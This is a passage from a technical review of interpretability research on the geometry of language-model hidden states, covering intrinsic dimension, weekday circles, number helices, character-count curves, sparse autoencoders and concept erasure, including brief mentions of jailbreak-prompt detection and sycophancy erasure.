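A simpler account is that the points in the two kinds of cloud represent different things. In the cloud of sentences, each point is a model's summary of one sentence, and the dimension depends on how many ways these summaries can differ. When a sentence is in order, the model can combine who did what to whom in the last token. When it is scrambled, the model can combine much less, so the summaries differ in fewer ways. In the cloud for one text, each point is a token in its context. The tokens of an ordered text share a subject and a line of thought, which restricts how their states vary. Scrambling removes that restriction by giving each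 token an arbitrary context. On this account, both results reflect what a model can extract from word order, and a high dimension does not by itself indicate more meaning.

### Meaning, predictability or style

Viswanathan and colleagues also connect dimension with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual next token. Its average over a text measures how poorly the model predicted that text. Texts with higher average surprisal had a higher dimension in all four models, from the early layers on. For OPT 6.7B, the rank correlation was about 0.7.

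They offer a partial explanation. A model computes its logits from the final hidden states by a linear map, so the two clouds have similar dimensions. The logits then determine the probabilities, whose entropy is the surprisal the model expects. In a simple case where every probability distribution over $D$ outcomes is equally likely, the average entropy is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac1k-1,$$

which approaches $\ln D-0.42$ for large $D$. It is 1.93 for ten outcomes and 2.60 for twenty. More dimensions thus bring more uncertainty, at least in this case.

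*Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) shows that the estimated dimension and the entropy of the model's predictions are not linked in general. Multiplying every hidden state by the same number $\alpha$ scales all distances equally, so their ratios and the estimated dimension stay the same. But it also scales the logits. A large $\alpha$ puts nearly all the probability on one token and brings the entropy close to zero, while a small $\alpha$ makes all tokens almost equally likely. A correlation in trained models is therefore an empirical fact about those models and texts.

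They also report that in their own data, the correlation between dimension and a model's loss largely disappears once they divide the loss by the length of the text. Their data consist of about 173,000 texts, including news, essays, reviews and abstracts, written by people and by many language models. Dividing by length is correct if the loss is a sum over tokens. If the loss is already an average, as it usually is, dividing again mainly makes the result depend on length. The two studies also use different estimators and very different texts, so the disagreement remains unresolved. In the Pile, the kind of source could also affect both dimension and loss. If code, for example, is both easier to predict and lower in dimension than conversation, the two quantities would correlate even if neither influenced the other.

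Pedashenko and colleagues found that genre does affect the dimension. They again used the tokens of each text as points, but estimated dimension from the shortest tree that connects them. In $d$ dimensions, the tree's total length grows as $n^{(d-1)/d}$, where $n$ is the number of points. Doubling the number of points multiplies the length by 1.74 in five dimensions and by 1.87 in ten.

| Kind of text | Mean dimension in Gemma-2-2B |
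|---|---|
| Scientific and technical | 7.5–8 |
| Encyclopaedia entries and news | 8–9 |
| Essays, opinion and fiction | 9–10.5 |

The genres ranked in nearly the same order in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and RoBERTa. Measurements by Pedashenko and colleagues suggest that this order arises simply because scientific abstracts repeat their technical terms and stories repeat less. Dimension rose with the variety of the vocabulary and fell with the amount of repetition between sentences. It hardly changed when they destroyed the meaning of a text but preserved its pattern of repetition. They infer instead that scientific writing is simple for language models and that fiction adds "semantic dimensions" such as personality and emotion.

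Repetition could reconcile this with the finding by Viswanathan and colleagues that replacing words at random raised the dimension. Random replacements destroy repeated words and phrases as well as the meaning. Shuffling leaves the frequency of each word unchanged but breaks up repeated phrases. Both experiments therefore disrupt meaning and repetition together. The perturbation that preserves repetition separates the two effects, and its result suggests that repetition explains the change in dimension.

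A comparison of reading levels also suggests that style affects the dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues measured 189 texts, each in an elementary, an intermediate and an advanced version. The mean dimension rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced ones, although the versions of a text presumably have much the same content. The researchers consider genre the stronger factor, but this difference is about as large as the one between science and fiction.

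To connect dimension with more specific properties, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states down into thousands of features, few of them active at once. Features for formal, academic prose correlated negatively with dimension, at around −0.3 to −0.4, and features for personal or narrative writing correlated positively at a similar strength. When they strengthened a feature during generation, the text took on the corresponding style. For example, an explanation of a car fault became a research report, or a story about a mechanic called John. This shows that the features control style, but not that style affects dimension other than through vocabulary and repetition.

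Viswanathan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise malicious prompts from their dimension at each layer of Llama, and it classified 90% to 94% of prompts correctly in three datasets. In one dataset, however, the harmless texts came from the Pile and the attacks from a collection of jailbreaks, so the classifier could do well by detecting differences in style between ordinary documents and prompts, without detecting harmful intent.

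### The whole space of sentence embeddings

The dimension of a topic, like that of a word category, needs to be compared with that of the whole space. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) gives participation ratios for three models that turn a sentence into a single vector. The paper uses them to simulate human memory by storing sentences as vectors and retrieving them by similarity.

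| Embedding model | Nominal dimension | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | 15.7 |
| BGE-base | 768 | 16.6 |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 16.3 |

Only 17 or 18 components accounted for 95% of the variance in each model. Ray Barman and colleagues call this a "dimensionality illusion" and argue that it makes stored sentences easy to confuse. If this finding holds for text in general, a participation ratio of 16 for texts on one topic would not be unusual.

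The shape of the spectrum is a reason for doubt. If 17 directions shared 95% of the variance equally, the participation ratio would be at most about 19, so a ratio of 16 means that the variance is spread fairly evenly over those directions, with very little beyond them. Large collections of text usually have a long tail. In the study by Schaeffer and colleagues, the responses on a single topic needed 60 to 110 components to reach just 90% of the variance.

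About twenty unrelated texts would produce such a spectrum in any model, because twenty points span at most 19 dimensions. Many sentences clustered tightly around twenty subjects would too. Three models of different sizes give almost the same ratio, which also suggests that the texts determine it. The ratio would count as a property of the embedding space only if it stayed near 16 with more texts and more varied ones.

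## Days, numbers and other ordered concepts on curves

Nobody knows in advance how many variables distinguish one text on a topic from another, so researchers can't compare an estimated dimension with a known correct one. Ordered concepts, such as the day of the week, the value of an integer or the count of characters since the last line break, are easier to check because a single number determines each one. Researchers can ask whether a model's vectors for such a concept follow a curve, how many straight directions the curve spans, and whether moving a vector along it changes the output.

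### The circle of weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) report the best-known example in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in hidden states, grouped features with similar directions, and rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the seven days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Other groups did the same for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

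The circle has an intrinsic dimension of one and lies in a plane, usually the one spanned by the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the features are active, and this strength sets the circle's radius. Engels and colleagues therefore compare the whole shape to a cone, which has an intrinsic dimension of two and spans three directions.

To find out whether models use the circle, the researchers asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral got 125 right and Llama 3 8B got 143. GPT-2 has the same circles but got only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions right, about as many as guessing would give.

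Engels and colleagues then changed the hidden state at the token for the day. They fitted a linear map from its five strongest principal components to a circle and moved the hidden state to the point for a different day. They set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state with one from a prompt about the new day. In Mistral, the answer depended on the angle of the new point.

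A good circular fit is weak evidence when there are only seven days. If the five components contained only differences between days, a linear map could on average reproduce five sixths of the variance of an arbitrary arrangement of seven points, even with the days in the wrong order. A second experiment is more convincing because it used the plane from the autoencoder's features, which the method had found without labels for the days. In layer 8 of Mistral, interventions in this plane worked nearly as well as those in the fitted plane. In layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still worked, but the plane fitted in layer 8 had no effect.

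### Seven points and the gaps between them

Seven points can be arranged around a centre in 360 orders, if clockwise and anticlockwise count as the same. In a plane chosen beforehand, the days would fall in calendar order by chance once in 360 times, though searching through many planes makes this more likely. Twelve months have almost 20 million possible orders. Chance is a poor explanation for the order, but order alone does not show that the days lie on a continuous curve. A smooth curve can be drawn through any seven points, so that claim depends on what lies between the days.

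Engels and colleagues found that the vectors for the days sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing in between. But when they wrote "very early" or "very late" before the day, Mistral's vectors moved towards the previous or the next day. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested that interpretation. They averaged hidden states for each day over 20 sentence templates, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved vectors along it at a steady pace. In layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the output little near each day and rapidly in between. In layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier reported smooth changes along the curve, but they had moved the vectors in a late layer.

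Gupta and colleagues then tested whether times of day lie in the gaps between the weekdays. They wrote sentences that gave a clock time and a day, and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekdays. Within the plane, the time turned a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned it by similar amounts. Moving a vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted departure time for a train by about a minute. A movement of the same size outside the plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

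Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either. They moved the vector towards the centre of the circle. When the two days were equally likely, the vectors were 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

In web text, vectors for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical distance from their average of 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this scatter came from contexts that shift the vectors for all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues removed this shared shift, the typical distance fell to 0.23 times the radius, and the vectors formed seven separate clusters.

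They describe the result as seven spokes. A spoke also has an intrinsic dimension of one, but position along it reflects how certain the day is, not which day it is. Measuring a dimension of one would therefore not show that the model represents the week as continuous time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that part of the staircase comes from the output scores of the weekday names themselves, and that concepts with continuous values, such as colour, may behave differently.

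### Addition away from the circle

The experiments of Engels and colleagues changed the day the model starts counting from, but they do not show how it counts. The model could rotate the vector around the circle or convert the day to a number and add.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The starting month and the number of months to add come together at the last token in layer 18, but a circular representation of the answer does not reliably appear there until layers 22 to 25.

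The main evidence comes from transplants between prompts. Feucht and colleagues located the small subspace that carries the sum and copied its contents from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months. The model then answered February, and across such transplants it was about as accurate as it usually is on months. When they copied the subspace's contents from a month question into an addition prompt, the model never answered with a month. It gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct.

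Most of this addition is done by 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward part. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the others there lowered it only to 86%. The model uses the same mechanism for weekdays and hours. In this model, the circle represents the day in the question, but the calculation happens elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may work differently.

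### The number helix

The addition mechanism uses several circles of its own. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had found them in the hidden states for the integers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They model the hidden state for an integer $a$ as a linear image of nine functions: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,5,10,100.$$

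They call the shape a generalised helix. Its intrinsic dimension is one, because $a$ determines every coordinate. It spans at most eight directions, not nine, because $\sin(\pi a)$ is zero for every whole number. The parts with longer periods are generally larger, so the participation ratio is below eight.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the experiment changed the first number in a sum the model had got right, then replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix's prediction for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21. The model's actual hidden state for the original number raised it by 8.34, its first nine principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. Removing the helix directions harmed addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal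 effect, so the flexibility of fitting nine functions does not by itself explain the result. The helix did worse than the principal components when the model had to multiply by 1.5, so the hidden states contain information about numbers that the helix misses.

Combining several periods helps a model distinguish numbers that a single period would place at the same point or close together. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3 and 13 share a point. The circle with period 100 separates them but puts neighbouring numbers only 3.6 degrees apart. On the circles with periods 10, 5 and 2, neighbouring numbers are 36, 72 and 180 degrees apart. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two Llama neurons that handle period 2, probability moved to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

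A straight line fits GPT-J's number vectors closely, but not closely enough for accurate addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted one with an $R^2$ of 0.997. Adding positions on this line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. The integers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so an $R^2$ of 0.997 leaves a typical error of $28.9\sqrt{0.003}$, or about 1.6. If the errors are independent and normal, the sum of two numbers has a typical error of about 2.2 and falls within half a unit of the correct answer only about 18% of the time.

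### Stricter tests of arithmetic shapes

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined the same three models at the final "=" of addition and multiplication problems. They ran four tests on each quantity, such as a carry or the last digit of the answer: whether a linear method can find it in the hidden states, whether it forms a specific shape, whether the shape belongs to that quantity or to a related one, and whether the output depends on it. Only 46 of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and preprocessing passed all four.

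In all 338 comparisons with a clear winner, the best shape was a torus or a ribbon, their name for a helix whose radius changes with the value. However, the only helix they tested had one period, so they did not compare the ribbon with the four-period helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark. The ribbon also includes the one-period helix as a special case, so its success refines the earlier result rather than refuting it.

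The ownership test rejected many more candidates. Kumar and colleagues removed the directions of related quantities and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. In 81% of cases it did not, so they classified the shape as inherited. For example, in $23\times17=391$, the final 1 depends entirely on $3\times7=21$, so a shape for the final digit may just be the shape for 21. The classification depends on which related quantities the researchers list. It also does not show whether the model uses the shape, since interventions affected the output for 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones.

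### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a longer range of values in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has lines of fixed width, the model has to predict when the next word won't fit. To do this, it needs the number of characters since the last line break, but its input is tokens of varying length.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the layer-2 hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve with an intrinsic dimension of one, and six principal components explained 95% of their variance. Individual hidden states vary in many more directions, but averaging removes nearly all the variation unrelated to the count.

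Deleting the leading components greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a more precise test, the researchers took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters, subtracted the average vector for that count and added the average for another count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing the vectors only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

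The model also has a curve for line width. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rotate one curve to line up with the other at a certain offset. They then respond most strongly when a certain number of characters remain. Together, several heads with different offsets give a precise estimate of how many remain.

### Why a curve bends through more directions

A curve with one variable can gain precision by bending through more directions. Take a closed curve made of $m$ harmonics of equal power:

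$$x(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,(\cos\theta,\sin\theta,\dots,\cos m\theta,\sin m\theta).$$

Apart from the scaling, which gives every point length 1, this is the curve that earlier illustrated the gap between linear and intrinsic dimension. Its intrinsic dimension is one and its participation ratio is $2m$. The squared distance between two points separated by an angle $\delta$ is

$$2-\frac2m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\cos k\delta\;\approx\;\frac{(m+1)(2m+1)}{6}\,\delta^2$$

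for small $\delta$. More harmonics therefore push nearby values apart without making the vectors longer. The table gives distances for 100 values evenly spaced around the curve.

| Harmonics | Participation ratio | Distance between neighbours | Distance between values 25 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.063 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.136 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.386 | 1.48 |
| 49 | 98 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

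Suppose each vector has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction. On the plain circle, a vector has about a 26% chance of crossing the halfway point to a given neighbour. That chance falls to 9% with three harmonics and below 0.01% with ten.

With 49 harmonics, neighbours are as far apart as values at opposite ends of the scale, so distance no longer reflects order. The vectors are easy to tell apart, but they take up 98 directions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same trade-off for character counts, where one direction is too few and a separate direction for every count is wasteful.

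Using few harmonics also produces ripples in similarity. With three, the similarity between two vectors drops to −0.44 when their values are 21 apart, then rises to about 0.02 at 35 apart, so values further apart can have more similar vectors. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained to recognise each count, which responded faintly to some counts far from their own.

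### Many features on one curve

The number of dimensions a curve spans is different from the number of features an autoencoder uses to describe it. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for character count, each active over a certain range of counts, on a curve that lies almost entirely in six dimensions.

A circle shows why the number of dimensions can differ from the number of autoencoder features. It lies in a two-dimensional plane, but the number of features needed to reproduce it depends on how many can be active at once. With the positive weights that autoencoders normally use, three features 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point exactly if two may be active at once. If only one may be active, three features leave large gaps, ten evenly spaced features leave an average squared error of 3.2%, and twenty leave 0.8%.

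Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a shape. In "capture", a small fixed group of features spans the whole shape. In "shattering", each feature covers its own stretch. In "dilution", many overlapping features together cover the shape. They trained autoencoders on artificial mixtures of known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and varied how many features could be active at once. For the same shapes, a low limit produced shattering, an intermediate limit produced capture, and a high limit produced dilution.

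In layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B, five types of autoencoder mostly produced dilution. Reconstructions of the curves for days, colours, temperatures and other concepts kept improving as the number of features rose well above the number of dimensions each curve spans. On the curve for years, some features were active for years ending in a particular digit, and others covered a decade. An autoencoder can therefore use many features for a low-dimensional curve, and counting them would overstate the curve's dimension.

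### When a curve copies the distances of a concept

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), Alexander Modell, Patrick Rubin-Delanchy and Nick Whiteley give a theory of when such a curve reflects the concept. They assume that the vector changes continuously with the concept's value. If no two values share a vector, the vectors for a concept such as the time of day form a closed loop, as the hours do.

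For the loop to copy distances as well, similarity must depend on distance in a regular way. Suppose that every vector has length 1, and that the cosine similarity of two vectors is a function $g(s)$ of the distance $s$ between their values, with $g(s)\approx 1-cs^2/2$ when $s$ is small. The squared distance between the vectors is $2-2g(s)$, so for nearby values

$$\|x-x'\|\approx\sqrt{c}\,s.$$

Adding up many small steps gives a path along the curve whose length is $\sqrt c$ times the distance in the concept. A straight line between distant points is shorter than this path because it cuts across the bend. GPT-J's number vectors partly fit this description. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that for numbers from 0 to 9, the straight-line distance between two vectors grows in proportion to the difference between their numbers, but over the range 0 to 99 it grows more slowly than proportionally.

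These conditions can fail in several ways. On the period-10 circle alone, 3 and 13 share a vector, so the curve does not have the shape of the number line. Continuity can also fail. GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that three-digit numbers occupy a different region. The factor $c$ may also vary along the scale. Claude's character-count features cover wider ranges at higher counts, so a step from 10 to 11 may be longer than one from 110 to 111. If similarity falls in proportion to $s$ instead of $s^2$, the distance between vectors grows as $\sqrt s$. The path's length then grows without limit as the steps get smaller, so it no longer measures anything about the concept.

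For weekdays, the assumption of continuity is trivial, because any assignment of vectors to seven isolated values is continuous. The theory can describe the order and spacing of the seven points, but it does not imply that the positions between them mean anything.

### Circles from word statistics

Dhruva Karkada, Daniel Korchinski and colleagues trace these shapes to the training text in *Symmetries in Language Statistics Shape the Geometry of Model Representations* (2026). The symmetry is easiest to see for months. Suppose that how often two months occur near each other depends only on the number of months between them, so that January and March are related in the same way as June and August. Write $f(i-j)$ for the association between months $i$ and $j$, counted around the year. Then for every whole number $k$,

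$$\sum_{j=1}^{12} f(i-j)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12}=\lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12},$$

and the same holds for the sine, with the same $\lambda_k$. The cosine and sine waves are therefore eigenvectors of the table of associations, in pairs of equal strength. If association fades smoothly with the interval, the slowest wave, $k=1$, is the strongest after subtraction of the mean. A model that keeps only the strongest patterns in the table will place the months on a circle. If it keeps more of them, it adds the higher harmonics that make a curve ripple.

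This account requires no knowledge of calendars beyond patterns of word use. Bhalla and colleagues interpret the distances as reflecting uncertainty between a concept's values, so nearby months are those a reader of the text might easily confuse. The circle is evidence that a model has learned these regularities, but it does not show that the model can use them, since GPT-2 has the circle but fails at counting days.

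How a model gets from the vectors to an answer remains unexplained. Llama-3.1-8B cannot do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, yet it usually converts 14 to February. When it gives the wrong month for a question like "What is twenty months after October?", it has often computed the sum, 30, correctly and failed only to convert it to a month. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works, although it is the step that depends on a year having twelve months.

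## Which directions in a region the model uses

Researchers can name a variable in advance for days and numbers, but not for most of what a hidden state contains. They start instead from a region of similar hidden states that vary mainly in a few directions. Counting those directions doesn't show whether the model's behaviour depends on them. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the behaviour changes.

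### Regions with a centre and ten directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into regions without using any labels. They fitted a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that describes a large cloud as many overlapping Gaussian clouds, each stretched in a few directions of its own. A hidden state $x$ in region $k$ has the form

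$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, and the ten columns of $W_k$ span its local subspace. The ten numbers in $z$ locate the state within that subspace, and $\varepsilon$ adds independent noise to each coordinate. Shafran and colleagues fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions at two layers of each language model, using 100 million hidden states each time.

Ten is not a measured dimension. They fixed it in advance, as a compromise between capturing the main variation and keeping the training feasible.

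Some regions are narrow, such as one for uses of the word "National", and others cover a broad theme, such as film genres. A concept like emotion spreads over several neighbouring regions. For 61% of 670 regions, a language model judge found the same theme in at least one of the three nearest regions.

The decomposition suggests two ways to change a hidden state $x$. One is to move it part of the way to a region's centre, to $(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k$. The other is to add a displacement $W_kv$ within the region's local subspace. In the film region, moving towards the centre made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more probable. Moving along one local direction made "fantasy" and "RPG" more probable, and moving along another did the same for "detective" and "espionage". In the "National" region, moving towards the centre made "Association" and "Museum" more probable. Moving along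 one local direction did the same for "League" and "Hockey", and moving along another did so for "Committee" and "Congress".

The local directions are arbitrary, because rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves fits the data equally well. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the subspace as the meaningful object. Even so, the judge found a pattern at both ends of nearly every column. Either most directions in these subspaces are meaningful, or a judge can find a pattern in almost any dozen texts. Labelling random directions in the same way would help decide between these explanations.

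### Copying a variable from one prompt to another

A stricter test uses a benchmark in which the researcher knows which variable should change the answer. The method has to find the components of the hidden state that carry that variable, such as the continent of a city. The researcher then replaces those components with their values from another prompt and checks whether the answer changes as expected. A fourth variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

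| Model and variable | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Single coordinates | Trained subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
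| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The regions beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks. A subspace trained with labels for each variable beat the regions on six, and by a wide margin on answer position. The regions also had some supervision, because Shafran and colleagues fitted them to the benchmark's training examples and used labels to select the relevant centres and directions.

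They then repeated the test on Gemma with the centres alone. Accuracy stayed at 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country, so the ten local directions added almost nothing for these. For answer position, accuracy fell from 80% to 39%. This drop is their best evidence that the model uses variation within a region. But leaving out the local directions removes ten of every eleven candidate vectors, so part of the drop could come from having fewer to choose from. Replacing the local directions with the same number of random ones would test this.

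A separate experiment steered the models' open-ended writing towards a theme. In Gemma, the median score, which combines relevance and fluency, was about twice as high as with autoencoder features. In Llama, it was about a third higher, except in layer 8. Directions trained with labels scored higher still, as did stating the topic in the prompt. The steering moved states only towards centres, so its success is not evidence about the local subspaces.

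### Why a low dimension does not supply one direction

A region with few dimensions may still have no single direction that represents a concept throughout it. For example, a circle has an intrinsic dimension of only one. If a variable increases anticlockwise around the circle, a small step upwards increases it at the rightmost point but decreases it at the leftmost point. Conversely, a flat set with 40 dimensions can have one direction that represents a concept everywhere.

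Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, looked for such a mismatch in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They used TwoNN to estimate a dimension of 34 to 53 across three layers, far below the 768 to 5,376 coordinates of the vectors in their study. They also compared a global concept direction for the whole dataset with the local concept directions at individual texts, and found an average angle between 77 and 83 degrees. At 80 degrees, a step along the global direction moves a state 17% as far along the local one, and the rest of the movement is perpendicular to it.

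For a person's gender in short biographies, the dimension was 365 to 461 and the average angle was 52 to 56 degrees. Avitan and colleagues conclude that a single direction summarizes sycophancy poorly, though they caution that the angles do not directly measure curvature.

Neither measurement isolates the concept. The texts used for the TwoNN estimate differ in much besides sycophancy, and the estimate may be low simply because their wording is similar. The angles could be partly due to noise. A random error is nearly perpendicular to the true vector, so an error 5.7 times as long as that vector would put a local estimate 80 degrees away from it, even if the concept had the same direction everywhere.

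Avitan and colleagues also tested more directly how many directions hold each concept, by trying to erase it. They edited the hidden states, then trained a new probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the edited vectors. Erasure succeeds if the probe does no better than always guessing the more common class. The first edit removes one direction, chosen so that the averages of the two classes coincide. The second also removes the two directions in which the variances of the classes differ most. Each edit is the same for every text. The table shows the probe's accuracy in per cent, averaged over 13 language models.

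| Concept | Guessing | One direction removed | Up to three removed | Local edits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety of a reply | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

Removing at most three fixed directions was enough to erase sycophancy in 12 of the 13 models, even though its local directions were at large angles to the global one. Erasing gender required edits that differed from text to text, although its local directions agreed better with the global one. These erasure results suggest the reverse of Avitan and colleagues' own framing, in which sycophancy was the main nonlinear case and gender was the linear baseline. The two analyses did not always use the same layers, but neither the dimension nor the angle predicted how many directions the erasure had to remove.

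For each text, the local edit method finds the principal components of the nearest unedited hidden states. It then computes which change would most affect the probe's prediction, keeps only the part of that change within the local components, and takes a small step. It repeats this for 60 rounds, retraining the probe every eight rounds. The aim is to keep the edited state among states that natural text produces, so that other information survives.

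To test that idea, Avitan and colleagues compared the local method with a version that could move in any direction. They allowed each version to lower accuracy on related information, such as a person's profession, by at most three percentage points. The local version stayed within this limit in 37 of 39 combinations of model and concept, and on average it reduced the probe's accuracy to the level of guessing. The unrestricted version stayed within the limit in 30 combinations and left the probe 9.8 points above guessing. But the local version also adjusted the size of each step to the distance of the nearest states, while the unrestricted version used one fixed factor, so the restriction to local directions may not explain the whole difference.

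All these outcomes are probe accuracies. The experiments do not show whether a model would agree with its users less if it continued from the edited states.

### Whether a subspace covers a whole concept

A direction that makes a model write about animals could make it write about dogs every time. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) test how much of a concept a recovered shape covers. They applied ten methods to six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four models. They then drew random points $s$ from each recovered shape and replaced the hidden state $h$ with $(1-\alpha)h+\alpha s$ while the model answered ordinary requests.

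A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, which is similar to precision. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, rises when the answers name many different animals from many classes, which is similar to recall. The combined score also includes fluency and whether the answer followed the request. These are the averages for Gemma-3-1B.

| Source of the points | Concept | Diversity | Combined |
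|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, from a difference of averages | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| One direction, trained for steering | 0.34 | 1.14 | 0.68 |
| Even scatter around the concept's average | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| One region of the kind Shafran and colleagues use | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Flat subspaces through the average, five methods | 1.50–1.64 | 1.49–1.55 | 1.54–1.59 |

The subspaces scored higher than the single directions mainly because they pass through the average of the concept's hidden states, whereas the single directions start from the origin. When Appapogu and colleagues moved the subspaces to the origin, the scores dropped. Changing the number of dimensions from 1 to 16 made little difference in this model. In the other three models, the even scatter did much worse, so the choice of directions matters more there.

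The diversity scores are weak evidence that each value has its own position in a subspace, because points scattered evenly around the average produced as much variety as points from the subspaces. Once an edit makes the model talk about animals, the model may supply different animals by itself. This could also explain why the answers often named animals missing from the data used to find the subspace, 72 of them with factor analysis and 41 with the difference of averages. A more specific test would be to insert the same point into many unrelated requests and check whether the model names the same animal each time.

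On the larger models, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better overall than the edits. For weekdays, a curve through the seven averages did best in Gemma-3-27B, but in Llama it did worse than the flat subspaces.

### Variance, decodability and use

A direction can matter in at least three senses. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, $\Delta$ the difference between the averages of two classes and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance within the classes. Let $f(h)$ be an output of the model, such as the logit of a word. The three quantities are

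$$v^{\top}\Sigma v,\qquad \frac{(v\cdot\Delta)^2}{v^{\top}\Sigma_w v},\qquad \nabla f(h)\cdot v.$$

We can measure a direction $v$ by the variance along it, by its decodability, or by the effect of a small step along it on the output. Decodability is how well a linear probe could use the position along $v$ to tell the classes apart. Only the effect on the output depends on what the model does with the hidden state afterwards.

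Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and reflects only position in the sentence. A second is +1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A third contains the same signal with noise of 0.5, and the later layers use only this one. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, the first coordinate holds 98% of the variance, so principal component analysis selects it. The best linear probe for telling plural from singular gives the second coordinate 25 times as much weight as the third, but deleting the second would leave the model's output unchanged.

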